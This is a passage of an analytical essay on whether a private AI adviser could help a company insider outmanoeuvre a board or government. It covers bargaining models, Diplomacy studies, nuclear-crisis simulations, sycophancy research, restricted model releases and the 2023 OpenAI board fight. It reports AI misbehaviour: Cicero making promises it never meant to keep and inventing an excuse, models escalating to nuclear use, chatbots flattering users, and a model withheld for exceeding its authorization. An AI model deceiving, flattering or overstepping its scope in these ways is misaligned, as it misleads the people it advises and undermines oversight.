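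Deadlines can matter even more. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two sides take turns making offers, and each loses part of the value with every round of delay. If the side that proposes first keeps a fraction d of the value after each round and the other side keeps e, the first proposer gets this share of the surplus:

(1 − e) / (1 − de)

In a bargaining model where two sides take turns making offers, if both lose 5% of the deal's value with each round of delay, the side that makes the first offer gets 51%. If that side loses only 1% a round while the other still loses 5%, its share rises to 84%. A company with two years of cash can wait, but one that must pay its staff next month cannot. The model assumes that both sides know how much each loses by waiting. Liang and Xu's result suggests that an agent can gain by only acting patient, but an investor who has read its company's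 accounts would know if the company can't wait.

Money helps negotiators mainly by letting them wait and pursue other options, and a large budget can be a disadvantage. In Zhu, Sun and colleagues' market, buying agents with the largest budgets got price cuts almost 9 percentage points smaller than those with the smallest. Some disclosed their budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the list price.

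Superhuman prediction could help a negotiator more than superhuman conversational skill if it revealed the other side's limit. Suppose the executive would accept as little as $80 million and knows only that the investor's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $80 million to $120 million. If she can make one final offer, her best price is $100 million. He would accept half the time, so her expected gain is $10 million. If she knew his limit, she could always ask for slightly less than it, and her expected gain would be almost $20 million. Current simulations predict individuals too poorly to reveal his limit, but private documents or a careless remark might.

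Whether a tactic works also depends on leverage. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites research on human negotiators in which displays of anger won concessions only when the other side had poor alternatives. An investor with other good places to put his money would have little reason to give in to an angry executive, even if an AI system told the executive exactly when to show anger.

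A hard bargain with a partner company one year may spoil the next year's negotiation, so the executive would need a system that finds gains for both sides as well as winning a larger share for her company. A ministry that depends on her company's AI and has no comparable supplier is already in a weak position. Even an average negotiator could get favourable terms from it, because her company has exclusive control of the product. But the ministry can improve its position by paying a competitor to catch up, or by threatening regulation, which a private investor could not impose.

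## How good is AI advice on political and business strategy?

The executive still has to decide whether to fight the vote, settle with her opponents or wait for one of them to leave the board. Forecasts and bargaining skill help, but she also needs a plan that still works after other people respond to it. Researchers know much less about how well AI can plan than about how well it can persuade.

Strategic advice is harder to test than persuasion. A persuasion experiment produces a result in a quarter of an hour, and researchers can repeat it with thousands of strangers. Allen and McDonald (2026) point out in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* that strategic decisions have high stakes, are hard to reverse and often lack precedents, and that feedback on them arrives late and is hard to interpret. For example, an executive who survives a vote to remove her may have had a good adviser or disorganised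 opponents. If good advice raised the chance of surviving such a vote from 50% to 60%, researchers would have to follow nearly 400 executives with the adviser and nearly 400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

Researchers can't run controlled experiments on high-stakes political and business strategy, so they have studied AI in board games, small businesses and simulated crises. Board games have a clear winner, but their rules are fixed, unlike those of politics and business. Studies of small businesses can measure real profits, but the owners rarely face an organised opponent. In a simulated crisis the opponent fights back, but nobody knows what the right decision would have been.

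### Diplomacy, a game of alliances

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power and compete for regions called supply centres, negotiating with one another before they submit their moves. Players need allies to get ahead, but the rules don't make them keep their promises, so the game is more like a boardroom fight than chess is.

Meta's Cicero, presented in 2022, played the board game Diplomacy using a planning program to choose moves and a language model to write messages that fit them. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. These results don't separate the effect of its planning from the effect of its messages.

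In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the strategic skill of Cicero, an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy, from its skill at communicating. They first had copies of Cicero play one another 180 times, with three of the seven copies in each game able to send messages. The most useful kind of messaging added an estimated 0.2 supply centres, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8.

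The researchers then ran 24 games between Cicero and people, and Cicero won 20. Players recorded their intended moves before each round of talks, which showed when a message had changed someone's plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9%. The players knew that a bot was taking part and became good at spotting it, which may have made them less willing to cooperate with it. They sent Cicero about twice as many messages as they sent each other, but told it about six times as many deliberate lies (273 versus 45).

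Cicero could also deceive. *AI Deception* (2023) describes games in which it made promises it never intended to keep, and one in which it explained a ten-minute technical failure by mentioning a girlfriend. Over all 24 games, though, Wongkamjan and colleagues found broken commitments in 0.76% of its messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to one another. Those rates are rough because only about half of the messages their software flagged were broken commitments.

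Cicero's strength was therefore in planning, which an insider could use without her opponents talking to an AI. But Cicero planned on a fixed map with a known list of legal moves. A company board has no such list, since a director can resign, call a journalist or propose something nobody had considered.

General-purpose models can now play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of the small model Devstral-Small. Larger models generally scored higher. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders broke the rules. Rewriting the instructions to demand constant attack raised Devstral-Small's win rate from 30% to 90%.

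OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with other players even as its army grew, but this may have held it back. When nobody could negotiate, it clearly outscored another leading model, Kimi-K2. When they could, its lead was small enough to be due to chance, and Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 hesitated to take territory from friendly players. No people played in these games, so they don't show how the newer models would do against human players.

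### Advice to real businesses

The best field test of AI advice is a study of 640 small-business owners in Kenya, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024). A random half of the owners got an adviser based on GPT-4 that they could question over WhatsApp, and the other half got a written training guide.

Between May and November 2023 the adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit, but its effect differed between owners. The *Management Science* version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that owners who had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well "may have benefited by over 15%". The gain for the stronger owners is less certain than the gap between the two groups.

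*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, attributes the gap to which advice the owners acted on. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but the weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying advertising, which raised costs without bringing in enough new customers. The stronger owners chose ideas that suited their business. One cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

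If this holds for harder decisions, private advice would widen the gap between skilled and unskilled insiders. An executive who has built a successful AI company has good judgement about products and hiring but may be a beginner at removing a director or influencing a minister. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one might give fewer generic suggestions. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a similar trial of an AI mentor with entrepreneurs in Kampala.

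Knowing where to use AI may matter as much as having it. In *Mapping AI into Production*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, researchers studied 515 fast-growing start-ups and told some of them how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The start-ups that received this information found 44% more uses for AI than the rest. Insiders at an AI company might have this knowledge before anyone else, even when outsiders can buy the same model.

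### Judging plans and carrying them out

Other researchers have asked whether AI can tell good business plans from bad ones. Allen and McDonald cite an experiment in which GPT-3.5's scores for start-up strategies correlated at 0.52 with expert judges' scores. *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) compares how language models and experts ranked two sets of 60 business models. Individual language models were often inconsistent, but their combined rankings resembled the experts'. Experts can be wrong, so agreement with them doesn't show that the AI judgments were correct.

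University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* tested predictions against real outcomes instead. Language models, 346 managers and three investors with MBA training compared 30 crowdfunding projects while the projects were still raising money. The best human results were correct in three out of five comparisons, and the leading models were significantly more accurate. This is good evidence that AI can choose among other people's ventures, but weaker evidence about strategy, because the ventures didn't change course in response to the judges' choices.

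In a test closer to running a company, Allen and McDonald had 34 language models play Back Bay Battery, a business-school simulation in which a manager divides a research budget between an established technology and an emerging one over eight years. The researchers changed the names of the company and its products so that the models couldn't recall published solutions. They scored each run on total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology, and compared the models with 249 MBA students playing for the first time.

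The best models from early 2025 beat the average student, and OpenAI's small o3-mini scored highest. Stronger models released later that year, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored below the students. These later models made good profits from the old technology but neglected the new one. In one run, GPT-5 stopped all research on the new technology, citing long lead times and a poor fit with the current market. When the researchers told the models to concentrate on the new technology, GPT-5 improved only slightly, while o3-mini invested so much in it that it did much worse than before.

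So a private model that leads on science questions may not give better strategic advice than an older public one. The students had an advantage, however, because their course covered this trade-off. The result also depends on how the researchers combined the three measures, and a shareholder who cared only about profit over those eight years might have preferred GPT-5.

Such a system would advise the executive rather than replace them, which can waste some of its ability. The Academy of Management summarises an experiment by Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim in which managers evaluated strategic options under time pressure. With AI, they considered more factors and felt more overloaded, but their predictions were no better.

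### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each side assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next action. It then announced an intention and chose its own action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table's win counts exclude games in which a model played against itself.

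| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached or passed tactical nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

Eight of the options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. No model ever chose one, even when it was losing. An adviser that never concedes could serve the executive badly, because her best available outcome might be a settlement that keeps her in a smaller role.

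The models also behaved differently under a deadline. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games and lost them all, but it escalated sharply when it faced defeat at a deadline. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on the eleventh of twelve turns and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. An executive who had tested her AI adviser only on unhurried decisions wouldn't know how it would behave the night before a vote. However, Payne notes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that included them.

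No human experts played Payne's games, but he cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, who gave language models and national security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario. They also didn't respond meaningfully to differences between opponents. The experts weren't necessarily right, and the games may encourage aggression, since they have a winner and nobody really dies.

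The sensitivity to wording is a problem regardless of who was right. An executive who tells her adviser that the directors are plotting against her may get more aggressive advice than one who describes the same events as a disagreement over budgets.

### Options, precedents and drafts

AI is most clearly useful for producing material for people to choose from. Ketkar, who co-wrote a study of AI-written business plans, says in Texas McCombs' *Need a Business Plan?* that AI can act as a "sparring partner" and help executives see past their blind spots. Allen and McDonald report that evaluators preferred business plans edited by GPT-3.5 to human versions, though only by 0.14 standard deviations. Results are more mixed for setting goals. *Generative AI Can Guide Goals, but SMB Strategy Still Requires Human Judgement* describes research in which AI proposed workable objectives for organisations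 and policies, but the objectives fell short as a set unless people improved them.

*Mean Articulation Machines* argues that language models excel at a strategic task to the extent that it depends on well-established, widely available knowledge. Past takeover fights and published court rulings are knowledge of this kind. Finding legal loopholes probably depends on such knowledge too, because statutes and company rules are long documents that a model can search for gaps. Allen and McDonald cite OpenAI's report that GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the US bar exam. But exam questions have settled answers, and none of these strategy experiments tested whether a court would accept a loophole found by a model. The insider's advantage is also likely to be smallest in finding loopholes, since her opponents' lawyers can ask a public model about the same documents.

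Much of what decides a boardroom fight is never written down, such as which director resents the chairman or who promised a vote to whom. The paper on the Kenyan trial suggests giving an adviser more information about its user's situation but calls this an open challenge. An insider could supply emails and board papers, though these might not show which colleague would stay loyal under pressure. Timing is also largely untested. In Diplomacy and Back Bay Battery, players move in fixed turns, so a model never has to decide whether to act this week or wait until spring.

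Csaszar (2026) argues in *Can AI Do Strategy?* that AI can do strategy if people can verify the strategies. He doesn't expect this to happen by a chief executive asking a language model for the company's next move.

### Advice that flatters its owner

An adviser can also mislead its owner by telling her what she wants to hear, which AI researchers call sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as biased selection, in which a system shows its user evidence that fits her theory instead of a fair sample. In one experiment, people tried to work out a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. Among those who used an ordinary GPT chatbot, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds.

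*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested how chatbot sycophancy affects 30 kinds of decision, including investments and donations, with 1,500 people. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, the conversations moved people away from their initial leanings, and the gap between those who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers who made forecasts had expected the gap to grow.

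Both results make sense if the effect of flattery depends on what the user has already considered. Suppose there are eight good arguments for calling an early vote and eight against, and each one changes the odds of success by a factor of 1.5. An executive who weighed all sixteen would put her chance of success at 50%. A flattering adviser mentions all eight in favour but only five against, roughly the ratio that Conlon and Schwardmann measured. If she had considered none of them, her estimate rises from 50% to 77%, because the odds become 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1. If she had already thought of the eight in favour and none against, her estimate falls from 96% to 77%, which is more accurate but still too optimistic.

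When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed a chatbot to flatter users more, it moved them less far from their initial leanings, though it didn't make them more extreme than people who had used no chatbot. Participants found it less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests that users don't want unlimited flattery. But these were brief, low-stakes decisions. An executive fighting for her job may be more eager for reassurance, and she might consult the same system every day for months.

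The ordinary chatbot also made people more confident that they had chosen well. This was partly justified, because it improved their accuracy on questions with a correct answer. But their confidence rose by a similar amount on questions that depended on their own preferences, where nobody could check whether the advice had helped. Someone deciding whether to remove a rival can't check the advice either, at least until it is too late to change the decision.

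The executive can reduce the risk by asking for the case against each option without revealing which one she prefers. Secrecy makes other checks harder. If only a few loyal colleagues know the system exists, few people can tell her that its advice is generic, and those people may also have reasons to flatter her.

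## How far ahead could a privately held system be?

An insider's system can be more capable than her opponents' for five reasons: it may be a newer model, refuse fewer requests, use more computing power for each question, be trained for a particular purpose, or have private data about the people involved. The size of the gap also depends on what her opponents can buy or download.

### How long companies keep their newest models

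Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Outsiders learned of it a month later, when a data leak exposed a draft announcement. The draft called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", according to Fortune (2026). On 7 April, Anthropic gave more than 40 organisations access but held back a general release because hackers might misuse the model (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published the same day, describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores.

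On 9 June, 15 weeks after its staff had begun using Mythos, Anthropic announced Fable 5. It was a version of the Mythos class, which Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) treats as part of a shift towards selective access. Within days, Anthropic took Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5 offline to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

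OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol that same day, but only to customers the Trump administration had approved. O'Brien (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that an executive order had set up voluntary government vetting of advanced models for up to 30 days before release. An official who helps choose the customers gains some power even without using the model.

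In September OpenAI chose a narrower restriction for its next flagship, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In November it launched GPT-6 Cyber, which specialises in finding and attacking software vulnerabilities, but only for a few customers whose identities it had checked.

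OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", a reason unrelated to hacking. It released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026)).

Most of these restrictions concerned cyber abilities, and none targeted persuasion or advice. When a company withholds a whole model because of its hacking skills, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, it also withholds whatever skill the model has as an adviser. If the company limits only the cyber abilities, as OpenAI did with Astra, an executive's opponents can soon have nearly the same adviser as she does.

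Developers may never release some models. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and which it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. In November, Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* relayed claims that many employees of both companies considered some unreleased models too powerful to release safely, and that insiders were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use. Neither company had announced such a policy. If one adopted it, its insiders would keep their lead until a rival built an equally good model.

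### What opponents could use instead

A board fighting the head of an AI company might not want to type its plans into that company's chatbot. It could use a competitor's chatbot, or it could download an open-weight model, whose parameters are publicly available, and run it on its own computers.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. It estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 of Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier.

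The lag varies by ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of six to seven months for cyber abilities and about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Its October 2025 estimate for general ability was three months. Nobody has published a similar figure for strategic advice.

Epoch's index compares open-weight models with closed models that outsiders can test, so the months of internal use must be added to the gap it measures. Adding Mythos's three and a half months would put a user of open-weight models seven and a half to ten and a half months behind an insider. Anthropic expected a longer lead in April, when one of its staff told Axios that other companies would need six to 18 months to release models as powerful as Mythos Preview.

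### Refusals, computing power, training and data

Public models refuse some requests that an insider's version might carry out. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model, so a company can give different users different versions without training a second system. But refusals have hardly limited persuasion. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots agreed to argue the assigned side in every conversation, so removing their restrictions would have gained nothing. The task was lawful political argument, and refusals might matter more for blackmail or impersonation. Even then, opponents can avoid refusals by removing the safeguards from open-weight models.

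More computing power has limited value if an insider spends it on repeating the same forecast. Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of one system and improved its Brier score by 6.6%. If averaging works by cancelling independent random errors, the expected score from n runs is B + V/n, where V is the error due to random variation between runs and B is the remaining error. Ten runs remove nine tenths of V, so V was about 7.3% of the original score. A million runs would improve the score by about 7.3% instead of 6.6%.

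Computing power is more useful in a search, where each extra attempt may find something new. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux operating system. This cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per vulnerability. An insider might search company rules and statutes for loopholes in the same way, although legal loopholes are harder to verify than software flaws.

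OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber does better than Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). This is a company's claim about its own product, but it suggests that training for a specific purpose, not just differences in refusals, can produce a gap between two models of the same generation.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that training can increase a model's persuasiveness more than size does, so a rival with a modest open-weight model could catch up by training it to persuade. The model may need to be above a minimum size, however. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, was worse than larger ones at changing its persuasive language when told to.

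The same finding could also help insiders. Post-training costs far less than building a new model, so a few people could do it without the company-wide effort that would attract attention. They might also have data that rivals lack, such as records of which conversations changed users' minds. Outsiders who tested the public version would not find out how persuasive the private one was.

Public models differ in persuasiveness. On immigration, the most persuasive of the four that Chen and colleagues tested in their first experiment moved 22.4% of people and the least persuasive moved 18.8%. On the minimum wage, the figures were 15.9% and 11.7%. Instructions made as much difference for one model: GPT-4.1 moved 17.1% of people when told simply to persuade, but 12.7% when told to rely on information. An opponent who picked the wrong public model and instructions might fall further behind because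 of those choices than because they lacked the insider's newer model.

Private data about individuals has added little to persuasion so far. Information can matter a great deal in forecasting, though, and ForecastBench's baseline models did far worse without the market price. Opponents may have better information than the insider. The directors who plan to remove the executive already know how they intend to vote, which her system can only predict.

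### What a lead in months is worth

The yearly improvement in forecasting scores gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy a lead is worth. Bastani and colleagues compared a model released in October 2024, which had a Brier score of 0.117, with one from a year later that scored 0.102, an improvement of 0.015. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had earlier estimated 0.016 a year. At 0.015 a year, a lead of m months improves the Brier score by about 0.015 × m/12.

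In the vote where the executive gains 10 if she wins and loses 10 if she is defeated, an adviser with a Brier score of B is worth 10 × √(0.25 − B) to her. This assumes that its forecasts are well calibrated, all equally far from 50%, and above 50% as often as below it. An adviser that scores 0.102 is worth 3.85. The table shows how much more a private system with a lead over that adviser would be worth.

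| Lead | Basis | Improvement in Brier score | Added value to the executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | Internal use of Mythos before Fable 5 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| 7.5 months | The same, plus the average open-weight lag | 0.009 | 0.12 |
| 10.5 months | The same, plus a seven-month lag | 0.013 | 0.17 |
| 18 months | Longest lead that Anthropic expected for Mythos | 0.023 | 0.28 |

Even an 18-month lead would make the adviser only about 7% more valuable. A small edge was worth far more in the earlier example, where the executive otherwise had no adviser.

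Opponents might also close the gap by using a weaker model well. Cassi's system ran on models that anyone could buy. Reviewing its forecasts against market prices was worth about eight months of progress, though that step can't help with a confidential vote. Lightning Rod says its forecasting model runs on a single graphics processor and that customers can deploy it privately, which would suit a board that wants to keep its questions secret.

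The board could also hire human forecasters. According to Good Judgment, in spring 2026 superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.039 on market questions, compared with about 0.059 for the best AI system (lower is better). That gap is larger than a year of AI progress, although the comparison uses human forecasts from 2024.

The yearly rate could be too low. Bastani and colleagues found an overall gap of 0.017 between AI and superforecasters, using a model run in October 2025. If AI had closed that gap by July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity, the rate was about 0.023 a year, which would make the improvements in the table about 50% larger. But progress could slow as forecasts approach the limit of what anyone can predict. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* argues that this limit depends on the subject, because an easy question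 in geopolitics is much more predictable than an easy one in sport.

### When a slightly weaker adviser is enough

The board may not need to forecast as accurately as the executive. If she proposes a settlement, the directors only have to decide whether it is better for the company than refusing. Suppose their adviser can estimate any proposal's value to the company to within $2 million, and they accept only proposals with an estimated value of at least $2 million. They will never accept one that loses money, however good the executive's system is, but they will sometimes reject a good proposal worth less than $4 million. An adviser accurate to within $1 million would let them lower their threshold to $1 million, and they would then reject good proposals only if those were worth less than $2 million.

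Liang and Xu's simulated procurement talks support this, since the weakest models often accepted loss-making contracts but mid-range ones almost never did. Participants in Anthropic's marketplace mostly did not notice when a weaker agent got them worse terms, but the terms were only slightly worse, and the participants had no second adviser to check them.

The board's position is much weaker if refusing would harm the company. A company that will run out of cash next month may have to accept an offer that its adviser has correctly identified as bad. Defence is also harder when the attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. If the board's adviser catches 90% of harmful clauses, each has a 10% chance of getting through. If the executive's lawyers insert 20, and the adviser's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

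Attackers can also benefit from moving faster than defenders. Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. Publishing a fix reveals the flaw, so an attacker without the best model can still succeed by acting before the update arrives. The executive might similarly call a vote before the directors have had time to consult anyone.

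Restricting a model can help defenders who get access before attackers do, but it can harm those who have to manage without it, such as a board that the developer won't sell to. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. But according to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers have complained that OpenAI's limits on its programme for defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

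### If AI research speeds up

All these estimates assume that AI keeps improving at roughly its recent pace. Forethought argues that once AI speeds up its own development, a delay of a few months could create an enormous gap. If the leading company's progress became ten times faster while everyone else's stayed the same, its insiders would gain 35 months of ordinary progress in three and a half months. At the rate used in the table, this would improve the Brier score by 0.044 and add about 0.53 to the adviser's value in the vote. Perfect foresight would add only 1.15, so even very rapid progress can't make forecasts of a single vote much more valuable. The gains from better AI in hacking, weapons design and the search for loopholes have no obvious limit of this kind.

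Employees cited in Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) say that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic already surpass every released system in AI research, maths and science. This doesn't show that progress has accelerated. If research sped up at both the leading companies and their rivals, the rivals might stay only a few months behind, but each month would represent more progress than it does now.

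A company that pauses training narrows its lead if rivals keep going. In 2026, OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and Anthropic postponed a stage of training to strengthen its safety measures. Delaying a release widens the lead, so insiders would have the largest lead at a company that trained at full speed but stopped releasing models.

A large enough gap could also defeat the board's strategy of refusing bad deals, which works only if the directors' adviser can estimate roughly how wrong it might be. An adviser several years behind might value a proposal at $10 million because it missed what one clause would let the executive do later.

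## Could better advice get a small group past a board or a government?

To get past a board or a government, an insider has to learn who really decides, choose a moment, shape what the decision-makers know, build a coalition and offer terms that end the dispute. Both sides at OpenAI took versions of these steps in November 2023, when the directors removed Sam Altman and took him back five days later. As far as reports of later testimony show, neither side relied on AI for strategy, so the episode is a baseline for judging what a private AI adviser would add.

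### Five days at OpenAI

A six-member non-profit board controlled OpenAI. It included Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. On 17 November, Sutskever and three independent directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications".

Brockman resigned, hundreds of employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft moved to hire Altman, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, proposed a new subsidiary for Altman, Brockman and other staff. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that the remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger that would have given Anthropic the leadership.

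Within days Sutskever signed the employees' letter calling for Altman's return. He later called this a "Hail Mary" and said he believed the company would otherwise be destroyed. Altman came back. Sutskever and two of the independent directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their board seats.

### What the directors knew

Much of what outsiders know about the directors' reasons comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another co-founder, accused OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's shift towards profit, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman had misled his board.

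Toner testified that no single event led to Altman's removal. She described a "pattern of behavior" related to his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). She also said he had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

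Altman denied being dishonest. He said there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

The directors' evidence also had a weakness, because secrecy kept them from testing it. Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, and he wrote the independent directors a 52-page document at their request. In an October 2025 deposition, he said that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati and that he hadn't checked several of her claims with the other people involved. He sent the document only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak and thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear" if he learned of them.

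### Arguments, jobs and computing power

Persuasion mattered most before 17 November. Four directors came to believe they couldn't trust Altman, largely through private conversations and one document, and their four votes were enough to remove him.

After that, the outcome depended more on who could leave and where they could go. The employees' threat was credible because Microsoft had jobs and computers for them. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and sold it computing at sharp discounts, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI board drama, 'amateur city'*. Employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI's collapse would have ended a planned sale of staff shares, which news reports at the time put at a valuation of about $86 billion. Many employees were probably loyal to Altman as well, and their signatures on the letter can't show which motive was stronger.

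Microsoft had its own reasons to prevent OpenAI's collapse. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that investing in OpenAI had made Microsoft massively dependent on it, and that Microsoft couldn't build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI at the same time (Exame's *Nadella chama conselho que demitiu Altman de 'cidade de amadores' em julgamento* (2026)). Nadella denied having demanded Altman's return, while McCauley recalled that Nadella wanted things restored to how they had been. Both accounts could be true, since Microsoft's offer of jobs to OpenAI's staff could have pressured the board without any demand from Nadella.

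Argument still played a part that week. Sutskever described a meeting in which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away. By his account, Toner answered that this could be consistent with the company's mission, and Sutskever disagreed. The argument moved him but not Toner because they differed about what the company was for. It was convincing only because hundreds of people had threatened to leave. Sutskever said he wasn't worried about losing his own shares, which were worth about $5 billion two years later, but he would have had reason to say so even if it weren't true.

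### What a private adviser would add at each step

Suppose the executive in the earlier examples now has a private AI system that helps with every step.

An insider trying to get past a board would begin by learning who decides. At OpenAI, six directors formally had that power, but Microsoft and several hundred employees could make the directors' decision unworkable. The insider could give her AI system the company's charter, contracts and pay records, and ask who could block a decision and what each of them would lose. This is mostly a search through documents, which AI does far better than it predicts an individual's vote. A good lawyer or a public model could also do it, so the system would help her but wouldn't give her much that others couldn't get.

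Choosing when to act is harder. The OpenAI directors needed to know how many employees would threaten to leave if the board removed Altman without giving details. AI has done worst on conditional forecasts like this one, about events with few precedents. A system could still track simpler things, such as when a funding round closes or a director's term ends.

AI could help her shape what people know by preparing summaries that leave out awkward facts, or by keeping her accounts to different people consistent. But her ability to withhold a document comes from her office, not from the AI. Deceiving directors to steer their vote may also be unlawful. And the directors could use AI to compare what she had told each of them. Inconsistent accounts of the kind Murati described would be easier to find in a searchable record than in the memories of people who rarely talk.

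A coalition needs people who will act together. Each OpenAI employee who considered resigning had to guess how many colleagues would do the same, until a letter with hundreds of names showed that many would. Davidson described the same mechanism among soldiers in a coup, who each back the side they expect to win. AI could find likely supporters, draft the letter and keep count, but OpenAI's staff did this in days without AI. They would have had much more trouble without Microsoft's offer.

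Finally, she must offer terms. Altman could take the job at Microsoft if talks failed, while the directors' main alternative was a merger that Sutskever was "not excited" about. Skilful bargaining wouldn't have done much to change that imbalance. Nor can skilful bargaining make a promise believable. In OpenAI's early years, Musk wanted full control of a for-profit company and promised to reduce it later. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports Altman's testimony that he doubted this promise because founders of successful companies rarely give up power. An adviser could suggest a contract that forces the handover, but people would then be trusting the contract rather than the promise.

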